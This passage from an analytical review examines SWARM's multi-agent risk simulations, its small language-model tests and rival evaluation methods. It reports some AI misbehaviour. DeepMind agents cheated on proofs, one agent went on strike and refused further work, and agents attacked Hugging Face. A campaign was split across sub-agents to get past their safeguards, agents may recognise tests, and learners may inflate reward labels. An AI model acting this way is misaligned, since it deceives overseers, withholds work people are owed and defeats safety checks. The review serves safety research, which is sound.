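The developers infer from this a critical threshold between 37.5 and 50 percent. In a population of eight, these shares are three and four agents, so no share between them can be tested. The 11 scenarios ran for a total of 209 epochs, or 19 each, which suggests about one run per scenario.

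In the preprint, the scenario with three adversaries among its eight agents also has two opportunists and three honest agents. The scenario with four adversaries has four honest agents and no opportunists, and two of its adversaries are adaptive. The scenarios also differ in their payoffs and audits. Any of these differences could have contributed to the collapse. To find out whether the number of adversaries matters by itself, one would replace honest agents with identical adversaries one at a time and keep everything else the same.

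Toxicity is a poor warning sign of collapse. It is lower in the collapsed regime than in the middle one, because it averages over accepted interactions and there are none after the collapse. Total welfare can also mislead. The red-team market finished with 110.12 even though it had stopped working, slightly more than the 108.50 of the strict-governance market, which kept working.

Aiersilan and Savitt say that the safety mechanisms themselves shut the system down in the red-team collapse. It is unclear why the four honest agents also stopped dealing with one another. Real agents might have reorganised. When Ng and Shen let language-model agents drop their partners, honest agents earned almost as much with 16 saboteurs present as before any arrived. If the saboteurs were added to the original 18 agents, they made up 47 percent of the market, well inside SWARM's supposed danger zone.

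Other systems fail with a much smaller proportion of uncooperative agents. In the fishery experiments by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, one out of four was often enough to ruin the resource. One agent can make a fishery collapse by taking too much, whereas traders who find each other can keep trading without the saboteurs. The critical proportion therefore depends on what the agents share and how they can respond, so SWARM's 37.5 to 50 percent should not be applied to other systems.

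SWARM's package page, *System-Wide Risk Evaluation for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, adds that tuning the rules delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and that detecting collusion was the critical measure. Both claims are about scripted attackers that never tried to hide their collusion from the detector.

### The purity paradox

The project page for SWARM (*System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*) reports that populations with 20 percent honest agents had 55 percent higher welfare than fully honest ones. It calls this the "purity paradox" and describes it as a measurement artefact that disappears when *ρ* is at least 0.5, where honest populations come out 43 percent ahead.

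They are right to distrust it. At *ρ* = 0, welfare leaves out all harm to others. But this omission can't be the whole explanation. In the published formulas, an honest agent's average interaction has a higher surplus than a deceptive or opportunistic agent's, even before any harm is subtracted. So a mostly dishonest population could reach higher welfare only by completing more interactions, unless reputation or some other part of the program made up the difference.

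The number it would need depends on which types make up the other 80 percent. The calculation below uses the mean values for each type and the baseline payoffs, counts harm against both sides, and leaves out reputation and governance costs.

| The other 80% | Accepted interactions needed for a 55% lead | Value of *ρ* at which the lead disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 2.0 times as many | 0.48 |
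| Deceptive | 1.7 times as many | None up to 1 |

The first row is close to the developers' figure of 0.5, so busy opportunists could well explain the paradox. Deceptive agents would keep their lead even with a full charge, because the harm hidden by their inflated scores would not be charged either.

### Tests with language models

Aiersilan and Savitt also ran three companion experiments with language models instead of scripts, to see whether their findings carry over. All the models date from 2024.

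In the first, agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in Concordia, Google DeepMind's framework for simulating groups of agents. They made 305 proposals, eight times as many as the scripted agents. Their average payoff was 0.544, compared with 0.551 for the scripted agents, and their average soft label was 0.752. Aiersilan and Savitt take this as a sign that SWARM evaluates both kinds of agent consistently. But agents can have similar average scores and behave differently, especially when the formula gives 0.69 to an interaction in which nothing happens. A forecast based on the scripted agents would have predicted only about an eighth of the actual activity, and total welfare depends on the volume of activity.

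The second experiment put Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet through 54 episodes with prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. None of 19 statistical comparisons was significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers run many tests at once. Aiersilan and Savitt describe the result as "strict alignment robustness", but a sample this small could easily miss an effect. For any comparison to be significant, the smallest *p*-value had to be below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. (A *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the prompts had no effect.) If the 54 episodes formed two equal groups, the prompts would have to shift behaviour by about one standard deviation for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The test would miss a shift half that size almost nine times in ten.

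In the third, GPT-4o Mini rejected about 73 of 80 possible trades in a market with deceptive agents. Aiersilan and Savitt interpret this as the caution economists expect from buyers who can't tell good offers from bad. Testing this explanation would also require offering the model trades in a market without deceivers, because if it rejected nine out of ten there as well, the deceivers would not be the cause.

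Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that a limited budget kept these samples small and reduced their statistical power. They also acknowledge that in the main experiments "all seven scenarios use fully observable agent types from a fixed taxonomy". This limitation may matter more than the small samples, because an operator who could observe types could exclude the deceptive agents and would have little use for soft labels or audits.

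Language-model agents also do things that the taxonomy doesn't cover. Clark describes Prover-beta, one of the DeepMind agents that found others cheating on mathematical proofs. It filed formal bug reports demanding disqualifications, then went on strike, writing in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until integrity was restored. SWARM's honest agents always work on their tasks. An honest agent on strike would resemble the deceptive type in making no task progress.

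### In defence of scripts

Scripted simulations are still useful. A script does the same thing under every rule, so a researcher can change one rule and attribute any difference in the results to it, as with the circuit breaker above. With language models, a small change in a prompt may alter an agent's behavior for reasons unrelated to the rule.

Scripted simulations also need little computing power. Aiersilan and Savitt ran their primary experiments on a MacBook Air. A run with a given seed always produces the same result, and the program logs every interaction, so anyone can check a surprising figure. Ng and Shen had only one run for each condition in their market of language models, whereas a researcher using scripts can do hundreds and always knows each agent's true type.

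Some real agents behave much like scripts. A misconfigured program that repeats the same error, for example, does not respond to a fine. Even agents that adapt need time to discover a new rule, so a scripted simulation may describe their behavior quite well in the first hours after the rule takes effect.

When agents do respond, the direction of the error in a scripted result is often predictable. An attacker that wants to do harm and is free to choose its method can always use the scripted attack, so it will do at least as much damage as the script if it chooses well. A rule that fails against the script will therefore also fail against the attacker, but a rule that stops the script may not. With incentives, scripts usually make a rule look less effective than it is. A charge that has no effect on a scripted opportunist may work on a real one, which can reduce its bill by taking more care.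 SWARM's results are therefore more informative when a safeguard against adversaries fails than when a charge for harm does.

### Agents that learn

The most direct answer to Lucas is to give agents a goal and let them work out how to behave. SWARM's usage page lists 38 kinds of agent, including some that learn from rewards or memory, so the software can already run such experiments.

The researcher then has to choose the aim, the available actions and the method of learning, and each choice can affect the result. Learning also takes many rounds. The self-interested agent described earlier earns more from careful work once it has to pay for 30 percent of the harm it does. The advantage averages 0.13 per job, but if the agent's pay depends on how each job turns out, single payoffs vary by about 1 in either direction. The agent would need roughly 430 jobs of each kind before the difference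 was twice its standard error. A SWARM run has 300 steps for the whole population, so many learners would still look just like scripts at the end.

A learner also learns whatever the simulation rewards. SWARM bases rewards on the soft label, so a capable learner might discover how to inflate the label, which would be useful for the designers to know. But it could not discover misconduct that requires actions the program doesn't include.

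Both the agents and the rules in a simulation can learn. *Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) combines repeatedly interacting language-model agents with a governing component based on reinforcement learning, and separates the network of interactions from the network through which information flows. If both the agents and the rules keep changing, the outcome may depend on which learns faster, so a result from one pair of learning speeds may not hold for another.

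### Open-ended populations

Another option is to give language-model agents a task, tools and a means of communication without deciding the types beforehand. The DeepMind experiment worked this way, and the researchers defined the categories of converts and whistleblowers afterwards. This approach can reveal conduct that nobody thought to script, and it is the only one of these approaches in which an agent can invent something like a strike.

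This kind of experiment needs many runs, a log detailed enough to reconstruct what happened, and someone to judge conduct that fits no existing category. The Next Web describes the DeepMind work as a case study rather than a benchmark, and most such experiments are closer to case studies. They can show that something is possible, but it is hard to tell how often it would happen or which of many circumstances caused it. A new model may behave differently, so the findings go out of date quickly. Agents may also realise that they are in a simulation.

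### Measuring properties instead of types

Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes giving up whole scenarios as the basis for evaluating agents, and measuring separate properties instead. The argument is that cooperation in a simulated game is poor evidence of cooperation elsewhere, for four reasons:

- Simple games leave out too much, while complicated ones make it hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
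- Language models respond to how a game is worded, and have probably read about the classic games in their training data.
- An agent that is bad at pursuing its goals may cooperate through incompetence, which gives false reassurance about more capable agents.
- An agent may recognise the game as a test.

The third reason is weaker than it was. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued a goal across many copies and several days, which is hard to call strategic incompetence. The effects of multiplying all the payoffs by a constant suggest that the other three reasons still apply to recent models.

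The proposal lists 27 properties in five groups. They include altruism, spite, how much an agent values future rewards, whether it keeps commitments at a cost, whether it can deceive, and how easily others can exploit it. Research would have two parts. The first would study how a property affects the outcome when agents interact. For example, the proposal cites evidence that agents use a shared resource more sustainably when they consider what would happen if everybody acted as they do. The second would measure the extent to which a given agent has the property.

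Describing agents by their properties avoids some of the trouble with the five types, because an agent can have several properties at once. It can be both spiteful and deceptive, or keep its commitments while caring nothing for anyone else. The proposal also distinguishes capabilities from propensities, whereas the single label "deceptive" does not show whether an agent tends to deceive or is only able to.

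The proposal is meant to distinguish agents that follow a norm only to avoid the consequences of breaking it from agents that comply without such calculation. The two can look identical in every test where breaking the norm would have consequences. An agent may also show a property in one group and not in another. Even if each of the 27 properties were simply present or absent, they could combine to give 2 to the power 27, or about 134 million, possible agents, which is too many to test each one.

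Anderson argues that systems of agents often lack the safety properties of the individual agents in them. In one of his examples, a hacking group split a cyber campaign among several sub-agents to get past the sub-agents' safeguards. Testing whether any one sub-agent would help with an attack might have found nothing wrong, because each was given only its own part of the work.

| Approach | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
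|---|---|---|
| Scripted types | A rule of conduct for each type | How agents respond to new rules |
| Agents that learn | An aim, a set of actions, a learning method and many rounds | Conduct outside the set of actions |
| Open-ended populations | Capable models, detailed logs and repeated runs | Causes and frequencies |
| Separate properties | A definition and a test for each property | Combinations, and effects that arise only in groups |

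The Cooperative AI Foundation is unsure how much its approach depends on the exact definition of each property, and whether leaving out an important one would make earlier work obsolete. It therefore still sees a role for simulations in testing predictions. Suppose separate tests find that one group of agents values future rewards much more than another. A researcher could predict that the first group will keep its agreements for longer in a market where reputation matters, and then simulate that market. If both groups break their agreements equally soon, either the tests measured the wrong thing or some other property matters more.
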